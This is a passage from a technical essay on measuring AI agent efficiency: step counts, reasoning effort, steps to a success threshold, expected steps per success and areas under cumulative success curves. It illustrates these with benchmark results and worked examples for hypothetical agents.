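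If an evaluator applies this rule to an agent's log, the way the agent packaged its commands no longer affects the step count. The drawback is that somebody has to judge every group. A person who already knows the solution can also group more actions into one step than an agent that isn't sure its last click worked.

### Work inside a step and work in parallel

A step can contain several model calls. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents on a task that involved creating a restricted user account. Agent S2 took 50 steps and just over 40 minutes, while GTA1 took 54 steps and nearly twice as long. At each step, GTA1 makes four parallel calls for a plan and a fifth to judge which plan to use. Over 39 tasks, planning and judging took up more than 90% of GTA1's time, and screenshots and actions about 1%. Steps also get slower as the conversation grows, and late ones take up to three times as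 long as early ones.

When workers run in parallel, there is no single sequence of steps to count. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaGUI, a system in which a planner gives parts of a task to several workers, each with its own desktop. The paper counts only the steps of the longest-running worker in each round and excludes the planner's calls. If three workers take 8, 10 and 30 steps, the round counts as 30 steps rather than the combined 48.

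By this measure, ParaGUI used about half as many steps as the strongest single agent and solved 46.4% of 233 tasks, 12.9 percentage points more than that agent. It also used less than half the tokens, so the saving wasn't just a result of the counting rule. Fewer steps won't always mean fewer tokens, though. As *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, elapsed time depends on the longest chain of dependent work, while cost adds up over all the work.

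To estimate the time saved, *SwarmBench* (2026) divides the total duration of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. A run with 60 minutes of calls that finishes in 20 minutes has a ratio of 3. But three sub-agents that duplicate each other's work could produce the same ratio, so it needs to be reported with a success rate.

Elapsed time also depends on the company running the model. In *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026), as load increased, the agents' response times doubled from about 2 seconds to about 4 on a standard pay-as-you-go service and tripled on reserved capacity. On a priority service, they stayed between 1.7 and 2.4 seconds. If an evaluator tests one agent at a quiet hour and another at a busy one, the ranking by time may mostly reflect the load on the service.

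### Thinking more to act less

An agent may need fewer actions if it reasons for longer before each one. Whether this saves money depends on how much each action costs apart from the reasoning. Suppose rereading the conversation costs 3 cents per action, brief reasoning adds 1 cent, and long reasoning adds 5. An action then costs 4 cents with brief reasoning and 8 with long reasoning, so long reasoning saves money only if it cuts the number of actions by more than half. If rereading costs 15 cents, the totals are 16 and 20 cents, and long reasoning saves money if it cuts the number of actions by more than a fifth.

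In general, let $f$ be the fixed cost of an action, $k_s$ and $k_l$ the costs of short and long reasoning, and $N_s$ and $N_l$ the numbers of actions needed with each. Long reasoning is cheaper when

$$\frac{N_l}{N_s} < \frac{f+k_s}{f+k_l}$$

The right-hand side approaches 1 as $f$ grows. Where actions are expensive, even a small reduction in their number justifies a lot of thought.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at six reasoning-effort settings. The scores depend on whether the model finishes each level and how few actions it takes. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

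| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

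In the standard harness, Astra scored far higher with maximum reasoning than with none, at a little over half the cost. This may well be because it needed far fewer actions when it thought more, but ARC Prize's post doesn't give the number of actions at each reasoning level. The post compares action counts only between Astra and human players, for maximum reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness.

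If an action with maximum reasoning cost at least as much as an action with no reasoning, the maximum-reasoning run used at most 52% as many actions. That condition might be false, because without private reasoning Astra may have written longer notes and reread them at every turn, making each action more expensive.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says that ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline of actions on a level. A weak agent could waste many actions before it is stopped, or fail so early that its run never incurs the cost of later levels. Failing early might explain why low reasoning effort cost less than no reasoning but scored only half as much. The difference could also be chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each result.

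The Provider Adapter results are easier to interpret because all six scores are between 96.7% and 99.9%, so failures can't explain much of the difference in cost. Cost falls with each increase in effort, by 26% in total. Even here, we can't tell how much of the saving came from fewer actions and how much from cheaper ones.

Changing the harness mattered more than changing the effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed long conversations, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

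OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings, but ARC Prize found a similar effect with Astra. Among the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. The number of tokens per action therefore partly reflects how much memory the harness gives the model.

More thinking doesn't always lead to better action. On four of the seven *Odysseys* tasks where GPT-5.4 scored zero, it wrote a long plan that correctly identified the pages to visit, then stopped after a few steps. Opus more often failed by gathering information until its budget ran out, without producing the document. Counting steps alone would make GPT-5.4's abandoned runs look efficient.

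### Whether actions measure experience

ARC Prize argues that the number of actions measures how much experience of an environment an agent needed, whereas cost measures how much computation it used. This works fairly well for ARC-AGI-3 because the games are new to the player and nothing changes between turns, so a player can learn more about a game only by acting in it. An agent that tries thousands of moves until something works has a much higher count than one that has understood the rules.

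Still, some actions add almost no experience. An agent might take 20 moves to cross a maze whose layout it already knows and learn nothing, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that its count includes carrying out a plan as well as exploring. Other actions reveal far more than a single move in a game. In a software project, one command can print a ten-line file or a ten-thousand-line log.

Agents can also experiment in ways that a step count misses. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, and Astra wrote models of the games and programs to search for solutions. Such a program can try any number of moves without taking an action in the real game. It seems fair to call this computation rather than experience, because Astra built the models from what it had already seen. But a coding agent can copy an entire project and test changes on the copy, and a lot of real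 experience goes unrecorded if only changes to the original count as steps.

The count also starts at zero for every run, whatever the model learned in training, so it measures only the further experience the agent needed during the test. ARC Prize suspects that models had already encountered its two earlier benchmarks during training. Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it.

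Tokens are an equally rough measure of computation, since a large model does more computing per token than a small one, and the token count leaves out the computing done by programs the agent runs in a sandbox. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats the action count as a summary of time and computation as well, which is hard to accept when reasoning adds nothing to the count.

Environment actions are the best unit for studying how an agent learns in unfamiliar surroundings, if each action reveals a similar amount of information. For assessing risk, it makes more sense to count only actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace. Customers need to know the cost in money if they are paying for the work, and the elapsed time under a stated server load if they are waiting for it. Model calls are adequate for comparing models in the same harness if every call contains one action. Evaluators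 who save the full log with token counts and timestamps can plot the same runs against any of these units later.

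## Steps needed to reach a threshold

Someone who wants to know how long an agent takes to get through half of a batch of tasks can read the cumulative success curve sideways. They pick a height on the vertical axis, go across to the curve and read off the step below. For a success rate $q$, the steps to threshold are

$$\tau(q) = \min\{t : P(t) \ge q\}$$

or in words, the smallest number of steps by which the share of successful runs has reached $q$. For agents A and B, it takes these values:

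| Success rate | Steps, A | Steps, B | B's steps divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4 | 11 | 2.75 |
| 50% | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 9 | 19 | 2.1 |

At every level that both agents reach, B takes between 2 and 2.75 times as many steps, so it's fair to say A is a little over twice as fast. But A's first five successes and B's first five may be on different tasks, so the ratio compares how fast the agents solve half of the benchmark, which isn't quite the same as how fast they solve the same tasks.

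### One run's score and the success rate of many runs

On some tasks, the score rises gradually. For example, an agent that has to speed up a program might make it 1.3 times as fast by step 10 and twice as fast by step 40. We can then measure how many steps that run needed to reach a given score. This differs from the number of steps by which half of all runs had succeeded. If we define success as a twofold speedup, we can also record the step at which each successful run first reaches it and build a cumulative success curve from those steps. A claim such as "50% by step 40" is ambiguous because it could mean that one run had earned half the available score or that half of the runs had succeeded.

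Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, used the term "time to threshold" long before the current agents. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, surveyed methods that reuse what an agent learned on one task to help it with another. *Transfer between RL tasks* (2021), a set of notes, lists five ways to measure whether the reuse helped, including the agent's performance at the start, its performance at the end, and the time to threshold, which is how long the agent must learn to reach a preset performance level.

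That definition counts steps during training, while the agent is changing, whereas the count for A and B starts after training has finished. An agent can therefore have a low $\tau(q)$ without learning anything during the count, and one that already knew the answers would have the lowest value.

### Fixed budget or fixed target

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms read a curve in two ways, which they call fixed-budget and fixed-target. With a fixed budget, they draw a vertical line at the budget and see how good a result each algorithm has found by that point. With a fixed target, they draw a horizontal line at the target and see how much work each algorithm needed to reach it.

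In their paper on *COCO*, a platform for testing algorithms that minimise mathematical functions, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) argue that it is better to compare the work needed to reach a fixed target than the results after a fixed amount of work. If one algorithm has found a value half as large as another's after 1,000 evaluations, that ratio has no general meaning, because how hard it is to halve a value depends on the function and the starting point. The amount of work needed to reach a target has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful, and "ten times faster" means the same thing on every problem. In their view, only fixed-target comparisons support such claims.

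The first half of this argument is weaker for agents, because the vertical axis of a success curve is a share of tasks, which also has a true zero. By step 10, A has solved four times as many tasks as B, and a customer with a 10-step limit can interpret that ratio directly. But the ratio doesn't hold at other budgets. It is 5 at step 6 and 1 at step 20. As Hansen and colleagues point out, a large budget can also hide differences, because both algorithms may have finished well before it ends.

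The second half holds for A and B because B's curve is roughly A's curve stretched to the right, which isn't true of every pair of agents. A July 2026 note on capability metrics from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, calls these two measures "score at fixed expenditure" and "expenditure at fixed score", where expenditure can be money, tokens or time. Most evaluations report the score at a fixed expenditure, while studies of falling AI prices often use the expenditure at a fixed score.

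If each new generation of models did the same work for proportionally less money, the spending needed to reach a fixed score would capture all of the progress. METR sees some reason to doubt that they do, because new models seem to improve most at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. It cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that the gains between generations came mainly from solving more tasks more reliably, and less from efficiency. When an older model never reaches the scores where a newer one improves most, we can't calculate how many times faster the newer model is at those scores.

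The better reading also depends on the decision it informs. Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis*, consider a user who wants to start with one algorithm and switch to another. The user needs fixed-budget results if the switch happens after a set time, but fixed-target results are more useful if it happens once the solution is good enough. Similarly, someone with a hard step limit needs the height of the curve at that step, while a company that wants an agent to clear half of a backlog before its staff take over needs $\tau(50\%)$.

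### An agent that never gets there

The earlier agent C, which solved two tasks at its first step and then gave up, was a deliberately extreme example. From here on, C refers to a better agent that still succeeds early or not at all. It solves five of the ten tasks, at steps 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4.

| Success rate | Steps, A | Steps, B | Steps, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 14 | 4 |
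| 60% | 7 | 15 | never |
| 80% | 9 | 19 | never |

C reaches 50% in 4 steps and B in 14, so C is three and a half times as fast at this threshold. B reaches 60% in 15 steps, but C has no steps-to-threshold value at that level.

Hansen and colleagues suggest several remedies for a missing value. The experimenter can run the algorithm for longer, though this looks unpromising for C, which had no successes in the last 16 steps. They can compare the final solution quality instead (80% for B and 50% for C), but this only ranks the algorithms, and the fixed target was meant to provide more than a ranking. Or they can calculate the expected steps per success, assuming the algorithm restarts after each failure.

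The safest result to publish for C is "not reached within 20 steps", together with the reason its failed runs ended. The budget gives a lower bound on the steps C needs only if C might have succeeded with more of them. In that case, if C's failed runs lasted all 20 steps, C needs at least 21 steps to reach 60%, so B is at least 1.4 times as fast at that level. If C had given up or was repeating the same mistake, a larger budget would not have helped, and B's advantage has nothing to do with speed.

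### Choosing the threshold

An evaluator who has seen the curves can make C the winner by choosing a threshold of 50%, or B the winner by choosing 60%. The choice of threshold can also change the winner among real algorithms. Doerr, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler*, tested twelve search algorithms on 23 problems. On one problem from physics, a simple hill climber was the fastest for every target up to a score of about 2,300, but slower than most of the others for higher targets. The best score any algorithm found was 2,420, so moving the target by about 5% could change the winner.

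Evaluators should fix the threshold before they see the results, and should usually base it on the intended use. If a user will check everything and only wants help with the easy half of the work, 50% is reasonable. METR notes that when reliability matters, going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, which supports a high threshold in such cases.

If no obvious use determines the thresholds, evaluators can take them from an older agent's results, as Hansen and colleagues do with a reference algorithm. They choose a few budgets and, for each one, use the easiest target that takes the reference algorithm longer than the budget on average. With A as the reference, and success rates in ten-point increments, budgets of 3, 5 and 8 steps would give thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. Sensible budgets are easier to pick than sensible scores, and the results are simple to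 interpret, since an agent that reaches 50% within 5 steps is faster than A at that level. However, the thresholds depend on the reference agent.

Several thresholds are better than one, partly because each is a noisy measurement. With ten runs, $\tau(50\%)$ is the step of the fifth success. If we resample the ten tasks as in the bootstrap described earlier, the 95% range is 4 to 9 steps for A and 9 to 19 for B. For C, 38% of the resamples contain fewer than five successes and so never reach 50%. C's measured value of 4 steps is low, but its curve stops at 50%, so one more failure would have left it with no value.

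Averaging steps to threshold is a bad idea because the average has to leave out the resamples that never reached the threshold, which are the worst ones. A median avoids this problem if you count them as taking more steps than any observed value.

### Expected steps per success

The restart remedy gives every agent with at least one success a finite number. Suppose an agent starts again from scratch whenever it fails and continues until it succeeds. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The average number of failures before the first success is then $(1-p)/p$. If a successful attempt takes $S$ steps on average and a failed one takes $F$, the expected number of steps per success is

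$$E = S + \frac{1-p}{p}F$$

A succeeds in eight runs out of ten, so it averages 0.25 failures per success. Its successes average 5.75 steps, and we again assume that its failures use all 20. The result is 5.75 + 0.25 × 20 = 10.75. For B it is 12.875 + 0.25 × 20, or about 17.9. A quicker way to get the same numbers is to divide the total steps, including those in failed runs, by the number of successes. With the totals worked out earlier, that is 86 ÷ 8 for A and 143 ÷ 8 for B.

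C has one failure per success, so its total is 2.8 + 20 = 22.8 if its failures also use the whole budget. C is the fastest of the three to reach the 50% threshold, but the slowest by this measure.

Hansen and colleagues call this quantity the average runtime. METR describes a monetary equivalent, the "cost-of-pass" that Erol and colleagues introduced in 2025, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. A's average attempt takes 8.6 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, so dividing steps by the success rate again gives 10.75.

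The total depends heavily on how failed runs end. If C gives up at step 5 whenever it fails, its total drops from 22.8 to 7.8, and it beats A. Doerr and colleagues use a version of the formula that counts the full budget for every failed run, so C would stay at 22.8 even if it quit early. Counting the actual steps makes more sense if someone would restart the agent as soon as it quit, because knowing when to give up is then useful. Hansen and colleagues similarly say that one can see the effect of stopping rules as a flaw in the measure or as a strength.

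The evaluator's step budget affects this figure in the same way. With a limit of 9 steps instead of 20, A would still solve eight tasks, but its expected steps per success would fall from 10.75 to 8. Published results should therefore include the budget alongside the figure.

A spent 10.75 steps for each task it solved, and reporting that figure requires no assumptions. Using it to forecast how long a user will wait for a success on a particular task requires restarts to be independent and to have the same chance of success each time. That is plausible for a randomised algorithm on a single problem, but much less so for ten different tasks. If C can't do five of them at all, restarting it on those five will never produce a success, while the formula predicts one after 22.8 steps on average.

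### What happens when agents try again

We can test the assumption with results from *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compares three versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The first was the original model. The second was trained further on software repair using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several independent attempts at a task. The third was trained with the paper's own method, also called FC-SWE, which adds training on second attempts in which the model is given its failed repair and the test results.

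In one experiment, they gave each version a completely fresh second attempt at the tasks it had failed.

| Version | Success rate, first attempt at all tasks | Success rate, fresh second attempt at failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 18.6% |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 17.0% |

Second attempts succeeded less than half as often as first attempts, whereas the two columns would be about equal if every attempt had the same chance of success. The most likely reason is that the first attempts had already solved the easier tasks. The same sorting effect misled researchers about when to restart WSAT.

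The error grows with the number of attempts. In their main experiment, Liufu and colleagues allowed up to eleven attempts per task, stopping at the first success and showing the model its last failure before each retry. The original model used 2.36 million tokens per first attempt, or about 8.5 million per success. With independent restarts, this second figure would stay the same however many attempts were allowed, but after eleven attempts it was nearly 24 million. Seeing the last failure probably didn't help the original model much, since its second attempts went slightly worse with this information than without it.

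They also compared the versions by steps to threshold, with tokens in place of steps:

| | Original model | GRPO | FC-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed, 50% threshold | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tokens per task | 8.22 million | 4.39 million | 3.15 million |
| Success rate actually reached | 50.7% | 54.1% | 52.8% |
| Attempts allowed, 60% threshold | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Tokens per task | 13.57 million | 6.29 million | 5.08 million |
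| Success rate actually reached | 60.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% |

The tokens per task are an average over all tasks, including those solved at the first attempt, rather than a limit on each task. If steps were averaged the same way, A would need 5.2 steps per task to reach 50%, not 6, because some of its runs finish before step 6.

On these figures, the GRPO version needs 39% more tokens than the FC-SWE version to reach 50% but only 24% more to reach 60%. The gap narrows mostly because tokens and solved tasks are measured only after whole attempts, rather than because FC-SWE's advantage shrinks on harder tasks. After two attempts, the GRPO version had used 3.29 million tokens and solved 48.5% of the tasks, just short of the first threshold. Its token count for 50% therefore includes a third attempt at every unsolved task, which took it well past 50%.

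A user who wanted to reach exactly 50% could give the third attempt to about a quarter of the unsolved tasks, chosen at random. This would use about 3.6 million tokens per task on average, compared with about 2.8 million for the FC-SWE version. The gap is then 27% at the 50% threshold, nearly the same as the 28% at the 60% threshold. Liufu and colleagues warn that their figures don't establish an exact speedup at equal accuracy.

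### Averages that mislead

Many papers give an average number of steps instead of a threshold. Here are the options for A, B and C, assuming that all failed runs last 20 steps:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean steps, successful runs only | 5.75 | 12.9 | 2.8 |
| Mean steps, all runs | 8.6 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Expected steps per success | 10.75 | 17.9 | 22.8 |

The mean over successful runs ranks C first because it leaves out C's five failures. The mean over all runs includes them, but it treats a failed run of 20 steps the same as a success that took 20 steps, so C still ranks ahead of B. Only the expected steps per success reflects that C achieved fewer successes for the steps it took.

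The mean number of steps over all runs also makes a less successful model look slow, as it did with the smaller web-browsing models in *Fara-1.5*. Runs were limited to 100 steps, and many failed runs reached that limit. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, the smallest model succeeded 57.3% of the time and the largest 72.3%. If both models took 20 steps when they succeeded and 100 when they failed, the smallest would average 54 steps and the largest 42. The main text of *Fara-1.5* says that more successful models tend to be more efficient, but the appendix attributes the difference largely to failed runs.

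The mean over successful runs has the opposite problem, because it penalises an agent for solving difficult tasks. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AoA, an agent that writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. AoA edits the structure of a proof instead of its text. The paper compares AoA with an agent from Amazon on 31 problems about proving software correct, using the same model for both.

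| | AoA | Amazon's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems proved | 29 | 15 |
| Mean tokens, each agent's own successes | 9.07 million | 8.28 million |
| Mean tokens, problems that both proved | 2.44 million | 8.28 million |
| Mean tool calls, problems that both proved | 37 | 239 |

On the problems that both agents proved, AoA used less than a third of the tokens that the other agent used. AoA's average over all its own successes is slightly higher than the other agent's because it includes 14 problems that only AoA proved, which took about 16 million tokens each.

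Xu and colleagues remove this bias by comparing agents only on tasks that all of them solved. But this leaves out the harder half of the benchmark, and adding a weaker agent would shrink the set of shared tasks further.

They also plotted the share of problems proved against the tokens and tool calls allowed per problem, and used the curves to find the budget each agent needed to reach a given pass rate. On miniF2F, a set of mostly competition-style mathematics problems, the gap between the agents' budgets stayed fairly even as the pass rate rose, so one threshold would describe it reasonably well. On the software problems, the gap was much larger at higher pass rates. Amazon's agent proved only 15 of the 31 problems, so it never reached 50%.

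## The area under the curve as a single score

A threshold tests the cumulative success curve at only one height, so an evaluator's choice of height can sometimes determine which agent wins. The area under the curve is the average height over all the steps up to a chosen limit. Over 20 steps, agent A's area is 0.57. If a user stops A at a random moment during those 20 steps, with every moment equally likely, there is a 57% chance that A has already solved a randomly chosen task.

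### What the area measures

If $t_{max}$ is the last step counted, the exact area under the staircase is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{t_{max}}\int_0^{t_{max}} P(t)\,dt$$

A run that first succeeds at step $T$ raises the curve from that step onwards, for $t_{max}-T$ steps. A failed run never raises it, so it has the same effect as a success at the very last step. Averaging over all the runs gives

$$\text{area} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \min(T_i,\, t_{max})}{t_{max}}$$

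where a failed run counts as $t_{max}$. With a limit of 20, these are the mean steps over all runs from the previous section: 8.6 for A, 14.3 for B and 11.4 for C. A's area is therefore 1 − 8.6/20 = 0.57, B's is 0.285 and C's is 0.43.

The area equals 1 − (mean steps over all runs / 20), with every failure counted as the full 20 steps. If C gave up at step 5 whenever it failed, its actual mean would drop from 11.4 to 3.9, but its area would stay at 0.43.

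The area can also be written as

$$\text{area} = \text{success rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{S}{t_{max}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the mean number of steps in successful runs. For A, that is 0.8 × (1 − 5.75/20). This form is handy for reading papers, because anyone who knows the success rate, the area and the limit can work out how long the successful runs took.

*TIDE* calls its version Area Under Variation, and calculates it by drawing straight lines between the points of the curve instead of a staircase:

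$$\text{AUV} = \frac{1}{2\,t_{max}}\sum_{t=1}^{t_{max}}\bigl(P(t-1)+P(t)\bigr)$$

This trapezoid formula counts every success half a step early, which adds the final success rate divided by $2t_{max}$ to the area. A's area rises from 0.57 to 0.59 and B's from 0.285 to 0.305. With a 20-step limit, the increase is at most 2.5 percentage points, but that can change the order of two agents with similar areas and different success rates, so it helps to know which formula a paper used.

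The area is an average over runs, so an evaluator can store one number per run and calculate error bars as for any other average. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024) gives the equivalent result for optimisation algorithms, whose solutions improve gradually. The area under the combined curve equals the mean of the areas for the individual runs. The paper recommends also plotting the differences between algorithms, since the area doesn't show when one of them was ahead.

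### Seventeen models in five environments

*TIDE* tested 17 language models, six of which reason at length before they answer. The five environments were:

| Environment | Task | Number of tasks | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 100 | 20 |
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid without falling into holes | 100 | 30 |
| Sudoku | Fill in a number grid | 100 | 20 |
| AlfWorld | Do household chores described in text | 140 | 60 |
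| WebShop | Find products in a simulated shop | 500 | 15 |

The models are no longer current. By August 2026, *SWE-bench Science* (2026) was testing DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The results still show how the score behaves. The last column of the table below uses the formula for $S$, plus half a step because the area is calculated with trapezoids.

| Environment | Model | Success rate | Area | Mean steps, successful runs |
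|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7% | 59.0% | 16.6 |
| AlfWorld | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 62.9% | 13.7 |
| AlfWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 50.7% | 29.0% | 26.2 |
| AlfWorld | GLM-4-32B | 37.9% | 29.0% | 14.5 |
| BlocksWorld | Ministral-3-14B | 72% | 39.0% | 9.7 |
| BlocksWorld | Phi-4-reasoning | 68% | 51.3% | 5.4 |
| BlocksWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 73.7% | 5.8 |
| BlocksWorld | DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 74.9% | 5.5 |
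| BlocksWorld | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 75.2% | 5.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied in AlfWorld, but their areas differed by 3.9 points because Gemini's successes took about three fewer steps on average. The step counts seem easier to interpret than the areas here, because a reader needs to know the limit was 60 steps to make sense of the 3.9-point gap.

In BlocksWorld, Ministral-3-14B solved four more tasks than Phi-4-reasoning but has a much smaller area under its curve, because its successes took nearly twice as many steps. If neither model solved anything after step 20, the step limit would have to be about 80 for Ministral's four extra tasks to offset its slower pace.

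Three models solved every BlocksWorld task, so their success rates are identical. *TIDE* presents this as a case where the area is especially valuable. The area does rank the three, but DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only about six steps in total across 100 tasks, so their order could easily be different with other tasks.

The area and the success rate usually rank models in the same order. The main results allow 680 comparisons between two models in the same environment. The area reverses the success-rate order in 21 of them, including seven that involve gpt-oss-120b in WebShop, and breaks all 11 ties in success rate. The general agreement is expected because the success rate is a factor in the area and varies widely between these models, from 7% to 100% in BlocksWorld.

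### Does the area carry more information?

*TIDE* argues in an appendix that the area captures more than the final success rate does. It rewrites the area as a weighted sum of the gains at each step. A gain between step $k$ and step $k+1$ has weight $(t_{max}-k-0.5)/t_{max}$, so earlier gains count more, whereas the final success rate weights all gains equally. Moving one success from a late step to an early one therefore increases the area but leaves the final success rate unchanged.

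The proof is correct, but agents with different success rates can also have the same area. The two AlfWorld models with areas of 29.0% have success rates nearly 13 points apart. An agent that solved six of our ten tasks at its first step, and none afterwards, would have an area of 0.57, the same as A. Someone who saw only that area couldn't tell whether the agent solves 60% of tasks or 80%. The area combines success rate with speed, so a reader needs a second number to separate them.

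Even together, the two numbers leave out most of the curve. The 2,220,075 possible curves that reach 80% with eight successes in 20 steps share only 153 areas. Two agents can match on both measures even if one solves all its tasks around step 10 and the other solves half immediately and half near the end.

### When curves cross

A's curve is never below B's, so A has the larger area at any limit that includes a success by A. Its area would also be larger if we gave some steps more weight than others. When one curve lies above another throughout, the area is a safe way to rank the two agents, although the curves already show which one is ahead.

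B and C are harder to rank, because C is ahead until step 14, when B draws level at 50%, and B is ahead from step 15. These are the areas for different limits, on the assumption that no agent solves anything after step 20:

| Last step counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.285 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

C outranks B at a limit of 20 steps, but the order reverses at 30, and B is still ahead at 60. At a limit of 10, C even outranks A, although A has solved eight tasks by then and C has solved five. As the limit grows, each area approaches the agent's final success rate, because the steps before the first success become a small part of the range. An evaluator who chooses the limit after seeing the curves has as much freedom to influence the ranking as one who chooses a threshold.

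A success at step $T$ counts in proportion to $t_{max}-T$, the number of steps left. With a 20-step limit, one of C's successes at step 2 counts for 18, while B's last four successes, at steps 14, 15, 17 and 19, together count for 15. With a 60-step limit, the same success by C counts for 58 and the same four by B count for 175. The limit therefore determines how much solving another task counts relative to solving tasks faster. One extra success at step 10 adds as much to the score as saving a total of 10 steps on other tasks if the limit is 20, or 50 steps if the limit is 60.

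That exchange rate is right for a user for whom a solved task loses value steadily and is worth nothing by the last step counted. It's wrong for a user with a fixed deadline, who cares only about the height of the curve at the deadline, and for one who pays for each step and could save money when C quits early.

*TIDE* set its limits roughly where the models' curves levelled off, which gives late successes some weight. In FrozenLake, for example, GLM-4-32B started no faster than Qwen3-4B-Instruct but finished at 67% compared with 59%, and it has the larger area. However, the limit depends on which models are in the test. A faster group would level off sooner and get a shorter limit, so late successes would count for less.

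*Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which studies agents that rewrite their own code, instead sets its limit at the median number of tokens used in five complete runs of a reference system. This prevents the new agents' own results from affecting the limit. A real deadline or a plausible range of budgets would be better where one exists. If a ranking changes within the plausible range, the evaluator should publish the curves and say where they cross.

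### A logarithmic axis

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms often plot the steps on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same width. Being done at step 2 instead of step 4 then counts as much as being done at step 10 instead of step 20. The area from step 1 to $t_{max}$ becomes

$$\text{log area} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \ln \min(T_i,\, t_{max})}{\ln t_{max}}$$

With a limit of 20 steps, this gives 0.35 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.33 for C. C now scores almost as high as A because its five successes all came within the first four steps. B would now need a limit of 150 steps to score higher than C, compared with 30 on an ordinary axis.

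Hansen and colleagues use a logarithmic axis for steps because it makes the area between two curves meaningful. The horizontal distance between A and B at a given height then depends on the ratio of their steps. B needs 2.25 times as many steps as A on average across the eight heights that both agents reach. This average is a geometric mean, which Hansen and colleagues prefer when problems differ a lot in difficulty, because one very hard problem can dominate an ordinary mean.

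A logarithmic scale makes sense for search algorithms whose running times range from a hundred evaluations to a million. For an agent with a budget of 20 steps, it weights the first few steps heavily. The gap between finishing at step 1 and at step 2 counts as much as the gap between steps 10 and 20, even though the first gap may reflect only whether the agent sent two commands in one call or in two.

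### Areas over tokens, money and time

Any resource can replace steps on the horizontal axis. *SWE-Effi* calculated four areas for each of 15 combinations of harness and model, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The limits were two million tokens, one dollar, 30 minutes of processor time for the harness, and 30 minutes of model response time, which it estimated from token counts. Four of the combinations solved 14 tasks each, or 28%:

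| Harness and model | Tokens | Cost | Processor time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover, Llama-3.3-70B | 17.3% | 27.4% | 27.9% | 26.2% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 19.7% |
| Agentless, Llama-3.3-70B | 26.8% | 27.8% | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| Agentless-mini, Qwen3-32B | 27.5% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 27.2% |

Agentless is well ahead of SWE-agent on tokens but well behind on processor time, because it runs many tests to check its candidate repairs. The choice of resource can therefore reverse a ranking, just as the choice of limit can.

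Several of the areas are very close to 28%, the success rate. Agentless-mini's successful runs used about 37,000 tokens on average, which is under 2% of the two-million limit, so its area for tokens is only slightly below its success rate. With such a high limit, the area adds little information about fast systems beyond their success rates. A limit of 100,000 tokens would separate them much better, but any system whose successes all took more than that would score zero.

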